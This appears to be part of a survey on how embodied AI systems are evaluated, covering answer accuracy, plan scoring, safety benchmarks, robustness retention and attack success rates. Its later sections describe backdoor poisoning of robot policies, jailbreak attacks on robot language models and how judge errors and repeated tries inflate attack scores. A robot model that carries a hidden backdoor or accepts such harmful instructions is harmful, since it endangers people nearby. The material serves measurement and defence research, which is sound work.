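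Papers also differ in how they score a system that declines to answer. Majumdar and colleagues treat declining as a wrong answer. When an agent with visual information declined, they substituted the answer that its language model gave without visual information. Some of their GPT-4 agents declined up to 55% of the time, so about half of the answers credited to those agents were produced without visual information. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, reward declining where it is appropriate. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs OpenEQA's questions with 1,636 that the agent should not answer, such as what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. The best of six models declined 42.79% of these, and people declined 91.17%. This rate has to be read alongside the rate for answerable questions, because one exploring agent, when given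 more detailed instructions, declined 99.46% of the unanswerable questions but also nearly all the answerable ones.

Accuracy can also depend on which questions count. Garg and colleagues tested an agent that gave a readable answer to only 128 of 800 questions and got 54 right. Its accuracy is 42.2% if only the questions with readable answers count, and 6.8% if all 800 do.

### Why 60% correct is not 60% arrived

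A navigation success rate of 60% and an answer accuracy of 60% differ first in how much of the score luck can supply. If *a* is the accuracy and *g* the accuracy of random guessing, then

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that the system has covered. The test of Garg and colleagues has two to four options per question, which makes *g* 33.0%, so an accuracy of 60% covers about 40% of that distance. With the 191 candidate answers of EQA v1, *g* is only 0.5% and the same accuracy covers almost 60%. In navigation, luck hardly helps at all. An agent that chose its actions at random reached none of the 200 targets in Garg and colleagues' test.

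This correction still leaves question-answering scores too high, because a language model can guess better than chance by knowing, for example, that fridges are usually in kitchens and doors are usually white. On OpenEQA, GPT-4 scored 33.5% without images, against 49.6% for a version that received them and 86.8% for people. Majumdar and colleagues tested the version with images on only 500 of the questions, so the gap between the two models is approximate.

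Garg and colleagues showed that an answer score can hide a failure to explore. Their agent moved through simulated homes looking for a target object, then answered questions about what lay along the correct route. It reached none of the 200 targets but still answered 45.5% of 800 questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% when given the name of the target's room but no images, and 57.4% with images from the correct route. The navigation failure was partly due to a rule that ended an episode after eight steps without a change of position, even if the agent was looking around. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes, and a higher limit might have helped the agent explore.

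Supplying images doesn't guarantee that a model uses what they show. In 69 of 116 questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images matched the correct answer, so a program that just counted the images would have scored 59.5%.

Researchers therefore need to score exploration separately. The 2021 survey lists three measures: the agent's distance from the relevant object when it stops, its smallest distance at any point, and the reduction in distance from start to finish. The reduction depends heavily on the starting point. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* starts agents at average distances of 0.94, 5.39 and 11.01 m from the object, and an agent that starts 0.94 m away can't get more than 0.94 m closer. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lowers the answer score itself when the answer has no basis in what the agent observed, so its scores are not comparable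 with OpenEQA's, even for identical answers.

### Scoring a plan

A plan can fail even if its words are nearly right. Suppose the reference plan is "open fridge, take bottle, close fridge". Swapping "open" and "close" gives a plan that starts by closing the fridge, but it still scores 0.67 on ROUGE-L, a text-overlap metric. In *RoboBench*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) object to text overlap because it captures wording but not whether a robot could carry out the plan.

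The alternative is to run the plan in a simulator and check the final state, for example whether the bottle is on the table. This catches impossible steps, but only if the simulator represents the relevant facts. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the simulator AI2-THOR, which has no "wet" state and so can't confirm that a robot has poured water. Unstable physics can also make a sound plan fail. The benchmark therefore also uses GPT-4 to judge, from the instruction and the plan, whether the plan would probably work.

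The two methods ranked the planning agents Lota-Bench and ProgPrompt in opposite order. On 300 tasks, Lota-Bench completed 60% according to the simulator and 38% according to the judge, while ProgPrompt completed 51% according to the simulator and 68% according to the judge. A paper that used only the simulator would therefore have disagreed with one that used only the judge about which agent was the better planner.

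Luo and colleagues combine elements of both. Human annotators list the required actions and which must come before others. For example, a robot may fetch the plate and the cup in either order but must open the drawer before reaching into it. A model judge awards up to 10 points for including the right actions. Starting from a photograph of the scene, it then works through the plan and awards up to 10 more for the required changes that would result, such as an open drawer. The judge simulates the plan without a physics engine, so the second score depends on how well it interprets the photograph.

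### How well model judges agree with people

Several of these papers compared their judges with human raters, as did *CityEQA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark set in a city, and *MemEye* (2026), which tests the visual memory of agents without bodies. *MemEye* used a newer judge, GPT-5.2.

| Source | Human check | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | 300 answers, 4 raters | Rank correlation 0.909 |
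| *CityEQA* | 100 answers, 2 raters | Rank correlation 0.85 |
| Wu, Zhou and colleagues | 300 samples | Correlation 0.88 |
| Yin and colleagues | 1,008 ratings of plans | Same verdict in 90% to 92% |
| *MemEye* | 71 answers, 1 rater | Same verdict in 97.2% |

These are good results, and the human raters in the OpenEQA study correlated with one another only slightly better, at 0.91 to 0.93. But when Majumdar and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 as the judge, the correlation fell below 0.7.

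A high correlation also doesn't show that two judges give the same scores. A judge that rated every answer one point higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, yet on OpenEQA's scale it would raise the result by 25 percentage points. Such a judge can rank the systems within one paper, but its scores can't be compared with another judge's. Percentages of matching verdicts look high whenever one verdict is much more common. GPT-4 accepted only 9% of the plans that an agent called CoELA made for hazardous tasks, so a judge that rejected every plan would have matched it 91% of the time. *MemEye* also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Its value of 0.94 is reassuring, although it rests on one person's ratings.

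Luo and colleagues report that their judge's scores correlate with human judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a simpler judge. They also had four models judge the same 200 plans. The average of the four judges' scores had a reliability of 0.948 for the points for correct actions and 0.854 for plan completion. By the standard conversion, a single judge's reliability would be about 0.82 and 0.59, so a plan-completion score from one judge deserves some caution.

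Another reason for caution about these planning scores is that GPT-5.4 averaged 73.74 without images and 70.91 with them, while people averaged 54.50. The scores therefore probably depend a good deal on general knowledge and on writing plans in the expected form.

### When success is the bad outcome

A higher success rate is usually better, and Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to safety. They write that a safe system's success rate, its two path-weighted versions and its goal-condition score should be "as high as possible". This makes sense if every task is legitimate and the danger is that something will disrupt the robot's work, but not if the instruction itself is dangerous.

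SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks, of which 300 are safe and 450 are hazardous, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. Yin and colleagues measure how often an agent refuses a task and how often it completes one, and they call the completion rate on hazardous tasks the "risk rate". *SafeMind* (2025) reports results on the same benchmark but calls this rate the "success rate", with an arrow to show that lower is better, so a reader who overlooks the arrow will rank the agents in reverse order.

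A single success rate for safe and hazardous tasks combined is meaningless. The benchmark includes 300 hazardous tasks with detailed instructions, matched with the 300 safe ones. An agent that successfully carries out every instruction, including the hazardous ones, scores 100%. An ideal agent, which completes every safe task and refuses every hazardous one, scores 50%, the same as an agent that never refuses and fails half the tasks of each kind.

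Separating the two halves solves only part of the problem, because an agent can have a low risk rate through incompetence. CoELA completed just 16% of the detailed hazardous tasks in the simulator, the lowest share of nine agents running on GPT-4, but it refused none of them. To separate caution from clumsiness, Yin and colleagues use the safe tasks as a control. Let *θ* be the agent's success rate on safe tasks that it doesn't refuse, and *α* the chance that it notices the danger in a hazardous task and deliberately fails. Its success rate on the hazardous tasks it doesn't refuse is then

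*θ*(1 − *α*).

If an agent succeeds at 60% of the safe tasks and 45% of the hazardous ones, *α* is 0.25. Deliberate failure accounts for 15% of the hazardous tasks (0.60 × 0.25) and lack of skill for 40%. The method assumes that both sets are equally hard and that skill and caution are independent. Plans in the two sets have similar average lengths, 5.03 and 5.12 steps, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty. For all nine agents, planning failures outnumbered refusals and deliberate failures.

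In another 50 of the hazardous tasks, the agent should finish the job but take a precaution, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. Refusing would be unhelpful here, so Yin and colleagues report three outcomes: completed safely, completed unsafely and incomplete. Whether a high completion rate is good therefore depends on which part of the benchmark it comes from.

Even correctly labelled results may not transfer between papers. The agent LLM-Planner refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks in Yin and colleagues' tests and 37% in *SafeMind*'s. It ran on GPT-4 in the first tests and GPT-4o in the second, which may explain the gap. But Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4 and three open models differed by less than 3% in their average rate of refusal and deliberate failure, so differences in the setup could also be responsible.

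### Scores for handling objects

LIBERO counts each manipulation episode as a success or a failure. CALVIN gives the robot a chain of five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and then moving a block, and ends the chain at the first failure. Its score, from 0 to 5, is the average number of subtasks completed per chain, normally over 1,000 chains.

The two scores can make the same skill look quite different. If a policy completes each subtask with probability *p*, whatever happened before, its expected CALVIN score is

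*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵.

With *p* = 0.9 this comes to 3.69, or 74% of the maximum, and the policy finishes the whole chain 59% of the time. Three papers could accurately report 90%, 74% and 59% for the same policy.

The benchmarks also measure different abilities. Luo and colleagues turned eight vision-language models into robot policies and tested each on CALVIN and on LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 50 trials per task. PaliGemma-2 came last on CALVIN, with an average of 3.41 subtasks, but tied for third on LIBERO, with 46.2%. Six of the eight LIBERO scores lie between 44% and 47%, so their order may be partly due to chance. These policies used one camera and a simple controller, and their LIBERO scores are far below those of leading systems, which are now close to the maximum.

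*A Survey on Evaluation of Embodied AI* (Hou and Gao, 2026) distinguishes final outcomes from signals about the process. Partial credit, as in the goal-condition score, is the simplest way to include such signals, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a robot has to open the fridge, pick up a bottle, put it inside and close the door, with a quarter of the credit for each step. One policy completes all four steps in half its episodes and none in the others. A second always completes the first three but leaves the door open. The first has the higher success rate, at 50% against 0%, but the second has the higher average progress, at 75% against 50%. The second policy may be easier to improve, but it never completes the task. Progress scores also depend on how the designers divide up the task. Counting "reach for the handle" as a separate step would change the total and the value of every other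 step.

Neither kind of score shows why a robot failed. In *NEBULA*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a failed pick-and-place could come from misunderstanding the instruction, misjudging the object's position, planning a bad path or moving inaccurately. They test such skills separately, keeping the other demands of each task simple. Most of the six policies they tested did well at perception and language, but nearly all failed when objects or goals changed during the task. They also measure how smoothly a robot moves by how little its commands change from one step to the next. A robot that never moves would get a perfect smoothness score, so this score too is useful only alongside a success rate.

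### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Suppose three systems take a navigation test, a multiple-choice question test and a chained manipulation test.

| | Navigation SR | Answer accuracy | Subtasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 4.0 |
| System B | 50% | 75% | 3.5 |
| System C | 62% | 76% | 2.0 |
| Random | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| Human | 90% | 90% | 5.0 |

One way to combine the results is to convert the last column to percentages and average. A second is to normalise each score first, so that random performance becomes 0 and human performance 100:

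(score − random) / (human − random) × 100.

A third is to rank the systems on each test and average the ranks, where lower is better.

| | Plain average | Normalised average | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | **66.7** | 65.6 | 2.00 |
| System B | 65.0 | **66.9** | 2.33 |
| System C | 59.3 | 61.9 | **1.67** |

A different system comes first under each method. The plain average is not adjusted for the scores that guessing and human performance would give on each task. B leads A by 15 points in question answering, which is a quarter of the range between guessing and human performance. In manipulation, 15 points is a much smaller share of that range, but the plain average gives both differences the same weight.

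Normalising corrects this but makes the result depend on the reference scores. If the question test used open-ended answers and had a guessing rate of 0%, A would lead B by 71.1 to 69.6 with the same raw scores. Researchers would also have to agree on whose performance counts as human, and the scale makes little sense where models can outscore people. On RoboBench's planning questions, a language model that couldn't see the scene would score well above 100 on it.

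Ranking needs no reference scores, but it ignores the size of the differences between systems. C wins because it leads one test by 2 points and another by 1 point, although it completes only half as many subtasks as A. Ranks also depend on which other systems are compared. Suppose two more systems enter, with answer accuracies of 65% and 70% and the worst results on the other two tests. A drops from third to fifth in question answering, and its average rank worsens to 2.67. It falls behind B, which has an average rank of 2.33, although neither system's scores have changed.

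All three methods let a high score on one task offset a low score on another, but a robot that has to find the kitchen and then pick up the bottle needs both skills. Adding SafeAgentBench would make this problem worse. Its risk rate would have to be reversed so that higher is better, which would turn CoELA's 16% into a safety score of 84. CoELA would get that score because it plans poorly, while a capable agent that refused half of the hazardous tasks and completed the rest would get only 50.

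## Measures of lost performance and attack success

In robustness and security tests, researchers measure each of these scores twice, once under normal conditions and once under a perturbation or an attack. They can describe the difference in several ways, and the same two results can make the effect look mild or severe depending on the measure they choose.

### One run, several results

Write *S*₀ for the success rate in the clean baseline and *S*₁ for the success rate under perturbation. The simplest measure is *S*₁ itself, the performance left. The absolute drop, in percentage points, is

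*S*₀ − *S*₁.

The relative drop is the share of its clean performance that the system loses,

(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀,

and the retention score is the share that it keeps,

*S*₁ / *S*₀.

The relative drop and the retention score always add up to 100%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim, so it depends on what the aim is.

Suppose a robot attempts the same 100 episodes twice, once normally and once under attack.

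| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds clean | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Fails clean | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

All of the following figures describe this one run.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance left | 64 / 100 | 64% |
| Absolute drop | 80 − 64 | 16 points |
| Relative drop | 16 / 80 | 20% |
| Retention score | 64 / 80 | 80% |
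| ASR among clean successes | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Failure rate, which some papers also call ASR | 36 / 100 | 36% |

The failure rate is more than twice the absolute drop because 16 of the 36 failures happened in the clean run too. The gap between the relative drop and the ASR among clean successes comes from the four episodes that failed normally but succeeded under attack. The relative drop sets these rescued episodes against the 20 lost ones, while the ASR ignores them:

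relative drop = ASR among clean successes − rescued episodes / clean successes,

or 20% = 25% − 5%.

An attack can turn a failed episode into a success by accidentally pushing a lost robot onto a better path. But the cause may often be luck, since many policies choose their actions partly at random. In an extreme case, a robot has an 80% chance of success in every episode. If it runs the same 100 episodes twice with no attack, about 16 of the 80 successes in the first run will become failures in the second, and about 16 of the 20 failures will become successes. The absolute drop is zero, but the ASR among clean successes is 20%. A paper that uses this ASR should repeat the clean run and report how many successes become failures without an attack.

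This may matter for *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which uses this ASR to measure how indoor lighting affects navigation. The paper lists an ASR of 0% for no attack, which is true by definition. On one test of 200 episodes, it reports 23.23% for random lighting and 60.38% for a constant brightness chosen to cause failure. No single number of clean successes out of 200 could produce both percentages. The fractions 23/99 and 64/106 would fit, which suggests that the clean results changed from run to run.

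### Drops, retention and rankings

The choice of measure can also decide which of two systems looks more robust.

| | Clean | Under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 20% | 80% |
| System B | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 30% | 70% |

B has the smaller absolute drop, but A has better retention because it keeps a larger share of its original successes. The absolute drop favors weak systems, since a system can't lose more than its original success rate, which is 40% for B. Someone choosing a robot for these conditions can ignore both measures and compare the performance left under attack, which is 64% for A and 28% for B.

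*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models under 22 perturbations and found the same kind of reversal. UniVLA fell from 79.00% to 39.68% and OpenVLA-OFT from 92.50% to 48.64%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39.32 against 43.86) but retained a smaller share of its original score (50.23% against 52.58%).

Small differences in retention should be interpreted cautiously, because an error in the clean baseline affects every retention score calculated from it. A third model, AVA-VLA, had a retention of 52.29%, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's. AVA-VLA's clean baseline was 95%, or 190 successes in 200 episodes. With two fewer clean successes, its retention would have been 52.84%, slightly above OpenVLA-OFT's.

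Papers with many perturbations often average the retention scores. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, a navigation benchmark, call the result the performance retention score (PRS):

PRS = (1/*K*) Σ *m*ₖ / *m*₀,

where *m*₀ is the clean score, *m*ₖ the score under perturbation *k*, and *K* the number of perturbations. The score can be either success rate or SPL. Chen and colleagues instead pool all the perturbed episodes and divide once. With the same number of episodes for every perturbation and a single clean baseline, the two methods give the same answer.

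The list of perturbations affects overall retention more than the method of averaging does. Ten of the 22 perturbations in *LIBERO-MOR* affect the camera images and only two affect the scene. Average retention across the seven models was 55.4% for the image group and 73.8% for the scene group. Counting each perturbation equally gives an overall retention of 57.8%, while counting each of the five groups equally gives 60.1%. Adding more of the easy perturbations could raise another paper's average further.

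An average can also be far from every result it summarizes. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 64% to 67% of its clean performance under three kinds of change to the instruction, but only 0.4% when distracting text was added. The average across all four changes, about 49%, may be a fair summary if they are equally common, but an attacker would always choose to add distracting text.

### Retention near zero

Retention is least informative for systems that rarely succeed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 4 of 100 clean episodes and 4 of 100 perturbed ones. Its retention is 100%, better than system A's, even though it fails in 96 of 100 episodes in both conditions. One more success under perturbation would raise its retention by 25 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for A. If the robot never succeeds in the clean run, retention is undefined.

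Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues note that PRS "saturates" for agents near the performance floor, and also report absolute scores. They give its range as 0 to 1, but individual ratios can exceed 1. For example, the success rate of one of their agents, L3MVN, rose from 50% to 51% when they reduced the precision of its depth readings.

A system with no skill doesn't always score zero. On a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 33%, a system that falls from 60% to 40% keeps two-thirds of its score but only about a quarter of its margin over guessing, which shrinks from 27 points to 7.

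High retention can also mean that a system never used the input that the researchers disturbed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changing the instructions caused an average drop of 25.3 points, the second-smallest of any perturbation type. The paper's explanation is that models depend less on the instructions than one would expect and may work out the task from the images.

Pass marks can also be absolute or relative. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which changes the robot's hardware setup, uses an absolute mark of 80% success and a relative mark of 90% of the model's own clean success rate. A model with a clean rate of 60% fails the absolute mark even before the setup changes, but needs only 54% to pass the relative one. A model with a clean rate of 98% needs 80% to pass the absolute mark and 88.2% to pass the relative one.

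### What counts as a successful attack

ASR has at least five meanings. The table applies them to a robot whose owner has asked for a bottle from the fridge.

| The attack succeeds if ... | Share of ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A clean success becomes a failure | Clean successes | The robot used to bring the bottle and now doesn't |
| The task fails for any reason | All attacked episodes | The robot doesn't bring the bottle |
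| The robot reaches the attacker's chosen outcome | All attacked episodes | The robot puts the bottle in the bin |
| The model accepts a harmful request | All harmful requests | The model agrees to throw the bottle at someone |
| The robot carries out a harmful action | All attacked episodes | The bottle hits someone |

The two definitions based on failure differ most for systems that often fail anyway. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present *AttackVLA*, a framework for testing attacks on VLA models. They define the ASR of attacks that disrupt a task as 1 minus the success rate, but warn that some of the failures may be due to the model's own limitations.

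In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail even without an attack. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off. When they showed the cue to models that had no backdoor, OpenVLA failed in 32.3% of episodes on average and the later OpenVLA-OFT in 5.8%. If every failure counts as a successful attack, an attack that did nothing would therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 32% on one model and 6% on the other. On a real robot arm, a policy with a backdoor failed in 90% of 80 trials with the cue and 40% of trials without it, so the cue raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points.

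Making a robot fail is also much easier than making it do something in particular. In one of their simulated tests, an earlier attack made OpenVLA-OFT fail its original task in 94.2% of episodes but produced the attacker's chosen outcome in only 35.6%. Li, Zhao and colleagues report both kinds of ASR in one table, along with a third for attacks that must keep the robot still. On OpenVLA, an attack that only had to cause failure averaged 100%, one that had to freeze the arm averaged 95.4%, and one with the hardest goal, producing a chosen sequence of actions, averaged 75.35%.

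An attack can make a robot dangerous without making it fail its task. In *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attack succeeds if the robot breaks a physical safety rule, for example by moving a cup of hot tea too fast near a person. The attack succeeds even if the robot delivers the tea, and it fails if the robot freezes and leaves the task unfinished. *ANNIE* therefore reports the relative change in task success separately and warns against using it as the main measure of an attack. It also advises against comparing attack success rates across its three levels of danger, since breaking a speed limit is not comparable to bringing a knife too close to someone. Safety violations need a clean baseline too, because a clumsy robot may break the speed limit without any attacker.

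*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success before any robot acts. A model receives an image and an instruction and must answer "okay" or "deny". An attack succeeds if the model accepts a harmful instruction. Acceptance is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the robot could do the harm. For example, the planning agent CoELA accepted hazardous tasks that it mostly couldn't complete.

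A fixed reply is easy to score. If models can answer freely, a model judge usually has to decide whether they complied, and its mistakes can make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for chatbots. Let *α* be the true ASR, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured ASR will then be, on average,

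*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems succeed. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3), so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16% (*t* = 0.76, *f* = 0.16), so the measured ASR is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that its errors caused the difference in ASR.

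### Matching the strength of an attack

Even with the same definition of ASR, a comparison is unfair if one attack had more freedom than the other. Papers on altered images usually limit the size of the change. Li, Zhao and colleagues write this as

‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*,

where *δ* is the change to the image, *ε* the limit and *p* the way of measuring size. With *p* = ∞, the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel. With *p* = 2, it applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

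In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 8 brightness levels gives a size of 800 with *p* = 2, and so does changing 16 pixels by 200 levels. With *p* = ∞, the sizes are 8 and 200. Reporting *ε* without *p* therefore doesn't establish how strong an attack was. Neither measure helps much in comparing an altered image with a change in the room's lighting or an extra object on the table.

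Differences in severity also make scores hard to compare. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues run their image and depth perturbations at a severity of 0.5 on two datasets and 0.6 on a third, so the retention scores for those datasets don't reflect equally severe conditions. The size of a model's advantage can depend on the severity too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean performance under mild motion blur but 2.2% under strong blur, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% under both. Testing only mild blur would have made the two models look fairly similar.

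*VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which calls its retention measure the R-Score, also found that the effect of noise in a robot's movements varied greatly with the noise setting. In *LIBERO-RIG*, the most damaging type of change differed between severity levels. At level 4 it was a mismatch in how often the robot receives commands, and at level 5 it was a rotation of the directions in which the robot moves. Differences between types of change shrank at level 5 because many scores were near the minimum. Testing at several levels avoids relying on one that is too mild or too harsh to separate the systems.

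The number of tries an attacker gets can matter more than the method. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot allowed one attack 392 responses per request and the other only one. The reported ASRs, 89% and 31%, are therefore little evidence of which method was better. They also sampled 50 responses to each plain harmful request from one chatbot, using very random sampling and no attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

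Repeated tries can inflate robot results in the same way. The robot in the earlier example has an 80% chance of success in every episode. If an attacker makes ten ineffective attempts on each episode and counts even one robot failure as a successful attack, the ASR will be about 89%. A fair control would also give the unperturbed robot ten tries.

Larger budgets produced higher ASRs in navigation. In one of Li, Tang and colleagues' tests, ASR rose from 63.21% with one lighting change per episode to 96.23% with unlimited changes. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also counts only episodes that succeed without the attack and fail with it, and its ASR rose from about 36% to 47% with a longer search.

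For backdoors, the budget includes the share of training data the attacker can alter. The attack introduced in *AttackVLA* averaged an ASR of 75.35% on OpenVLA when the attacker controlled 4% of the demonstrations. Huang, Chen and colleagues adapted it to a 1% limit and measured an ASR of 10.6%. They also used a different target task, so the budget may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the two ASRs could easily mistake them for results from different attacks.

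Finally, papers have to report whether perturbations were applied singly or together. Chen and colleagues apply one at a time, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a loss. But a real robot may face a blurred camera and a slow network at once, and separate tests don't show how well it would cope. Suppose blur alone leaves 70% of clean successes intact and delay alone leaves 80%. If the combination causes all of these failures and no others, between 50% and 70% of clean successes will survive, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap. The rate could fall below 50% if the robot can cope with either problem alone but not with both.

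### What a defence costs

A defence can change how a system performs normally as well as under attack. Suppose someone adds a defence to the robot from the 100-episode example.

| | Clean | Under attack | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 80% |
| With the defence | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 97% |

The drop almost disappears, but mostly because the robot now succeeds less often in normal episodes. The defence gains 4 successes per 100 attacked episodes and loses 10 per 100 normal ones. If all failures are equally bad, it is worth having only when more than 71% of episodes (10/14) are under attack. A paper that measured the defended robot's retention against its new clean baseline and left out the old baseline would not show this loss.

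Li, Zhao and colleagues found that a defence that added protective text to the instructions reduced the rate of the attacker's chosen outcome from 75.35% to 0%, but also reduced success on clean inputs to 0%. The attack success rate (ASR) under this defence is therefore 0% if only the attacker's chosen outcome counts as a successful attack, but 100% if any failure counts.

Partial damage is harder to spot. When Huang, Chen and colleagues retrained a model on clean data to remove a backdoor, attack success fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%. They suspect that part of the apparent improvement came from the model handling objects less well in general. They also report a "retention" of 85% for this test, meaning the share of the attack's success that survived the defence. A higher retention score is therefore worse here, unlike in a robustness test.

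For systems that can refuse, the cost includes wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Yeke and colleagues pair each harmful instruction with a harmless one for the same image and calculate four scores. For an attack *A*,

ASR(*A*) = harmful instructions accepted under *A* / all harmful instructions.

Their security rate (SR) averages this over the set of attacks, of size *n*, and subtracts the result from 1:

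SR = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ ASR(*A*).

The utility rate (UR) is the share of harmless instructions that the model accepts, so 1 − UR is the rate of wrongful refusals:

UR = harmless instructions accepted / all harmless instructions.

The last score, the security–utility harmonic mean (SU-HM), combines the two rates:

SU-HM = 2 · SR · UR / (SR + UR).

In *RoboJailBench*, an SR of 90% means that the model refused 90% of harmful requests. Almost everywhere else in embodied AI, including navigation, SR means success rate, the share of tasks a robot completed.

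The harmonic mean is a sensible guard against one-sided defences. A model that refuses everything has an SR of 100% and a UR of 0%, so an ordinary average would give it 50%, while SU-HM gives it 0%. But SU-HM treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. A model that accepts 40% of harmful requests and all harmless ones (SR 60%, UR 100%) scores 75%, the same as a model that refuses all harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones (SR 100%, UR 60%). Most people would want to know which kind of error a model makes before using it.

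The security rate also averages over attacks, so it can hide a serious weakness. On driving images, one defended model accepted every harmful instruction under one attack, 82% under another and none under the remaining two. Its security rate was 54.5%, but an attacker who knew which method to use would have succeeded every time. Papers should therefore report the worst ASR beside the average.

UR also cannot replace a clean success rate, because it counts a harmless request as a success once the model answers "okay", even if the robot would then drop the bottle. A defence that slows a robot down or makes its grip less accurate could leave UR at 100%, and only running the tasks would reveal the damage.

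## Private, purpose-built and shared test data

Two papers can use the same metric and calculate it in the same way but test their systems on different episodes. Whether others can notice or correct the mismatch depends on who can access the test data and what the researchers did to it before testing.

### What another team can check and repeat

Test data fall into four cases.

| Test data | What another team can check | What it can repeat |
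|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Whether the paper's numbers agree with one another | At best, a similar test on other data |
| Made for one study and released | The tasks, labels and success rules | The whole test, with the same systems or new ones |
| Shared dataset, adapted or sampled | The original data, plus the changes if the authors publish them | The test, if the authors publish the list of episodes |
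| Shared dataset, unchanged | The data, and the score against those in other papers | The test, and the comparison with earlier results if the settings match |

When test data is unreleased, readers have to rely on the paper's description of it. Private training data is also a problem, because nobody can tell whether a test object is new to a model without knowing what the model trained on. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to test VLA models on unfamiliar objects but couldn't inspect the private data used to train π0. They checked only BridgeV2, the public dataset on which they fine-tuned it. "Unfamiliar" in their results therefore means absent from BridgeV2, and some of the objects may have been in π0's earlier training data. Physical test setups can't be released the way data can, and Fang, Zhang and colleagues also point out that institutions design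 their real-robot setups in isolation, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Other researchers can use a purpose-built dataset once it is released, but a new dataset has no earlier scores to compare against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built new training and test data for robot manipulation in *LIBERO-X*, so they had to train and test five existing models themselves before they could make any comparisons.

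Adapting a shared dataset can change a model's score substantially. Fang and colleagues expanded SimplerEnv, a simulated manipulation benchmark, from 4 tasks to 50. A fine-tuned π0 succeeded in 47.6% of episodes on the original tasks but averaged 30.4% over the whole suite. Comparing the 30.4% with another paper's score on the original four tasks would therefore underrate the model by about 17 points. Fang and colleagues released the expanded suite, so other teams can avoid this mistake.

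LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks, and running them all is slow, so it is common to test on a sample. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) runs its own policies once on each of 1,506 tasks, 15% of the total, and takes other models' scores from the original publication. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) uses 420 variants, 60 for each of the seven kinds of change. This weights the seven kinds equally, unlike the full benchmark. In *LIBERO-Plus*, π0 scores 53.6% overall, but the plain average of its seven category scores is 56.1%.

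A small sample can still work well. The model π0.5 scored 85.5% on the 420 variants and 85.7% as a baseline in *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a rival robot policy. Within one study, a sample also allows a fair comparison as long as every system runs on the same episodes.

Even when nobody has altered a dataset, the images a robot receives in testing can differ from those in the training demonstrations. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), which presents a method for learning from few demonstrations, ran LIBERO through the software package LeRobot. One group of scenes was darker than in the training demonstrations, with an average pixel value of 102 instead of 137, so the paper doesn't treat results on that group as directly comparable.

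### Eight datasets for safe navigation

The survey of navigation safety by Wang and colleagues lists eight evaluation datasets, which illustrate how little this research has in common. The last column below is a classification based on the survey's descriptions.

| What the dataset covers | Where the data come from | Size | Made to test safety or attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How natural physical attacks look | Driving images | 2,688 images | Yes |
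| Household tasks in photorealistic homes | The older benchmark ALFRED, with human annotation | 150 scenes | No |
| Finding a series of targets | Scans of real buildings | 312 categories | No |
| Planning household tasks | ALFRED and one other benchmark | 308 tasks | No |
| Planning around physical risks | GPT-4o | 2,636 samples | Yes |
| Planning safe and hazardous tasks (SafeAgentBench) | GPT-4 | 750 tasks | Yes |
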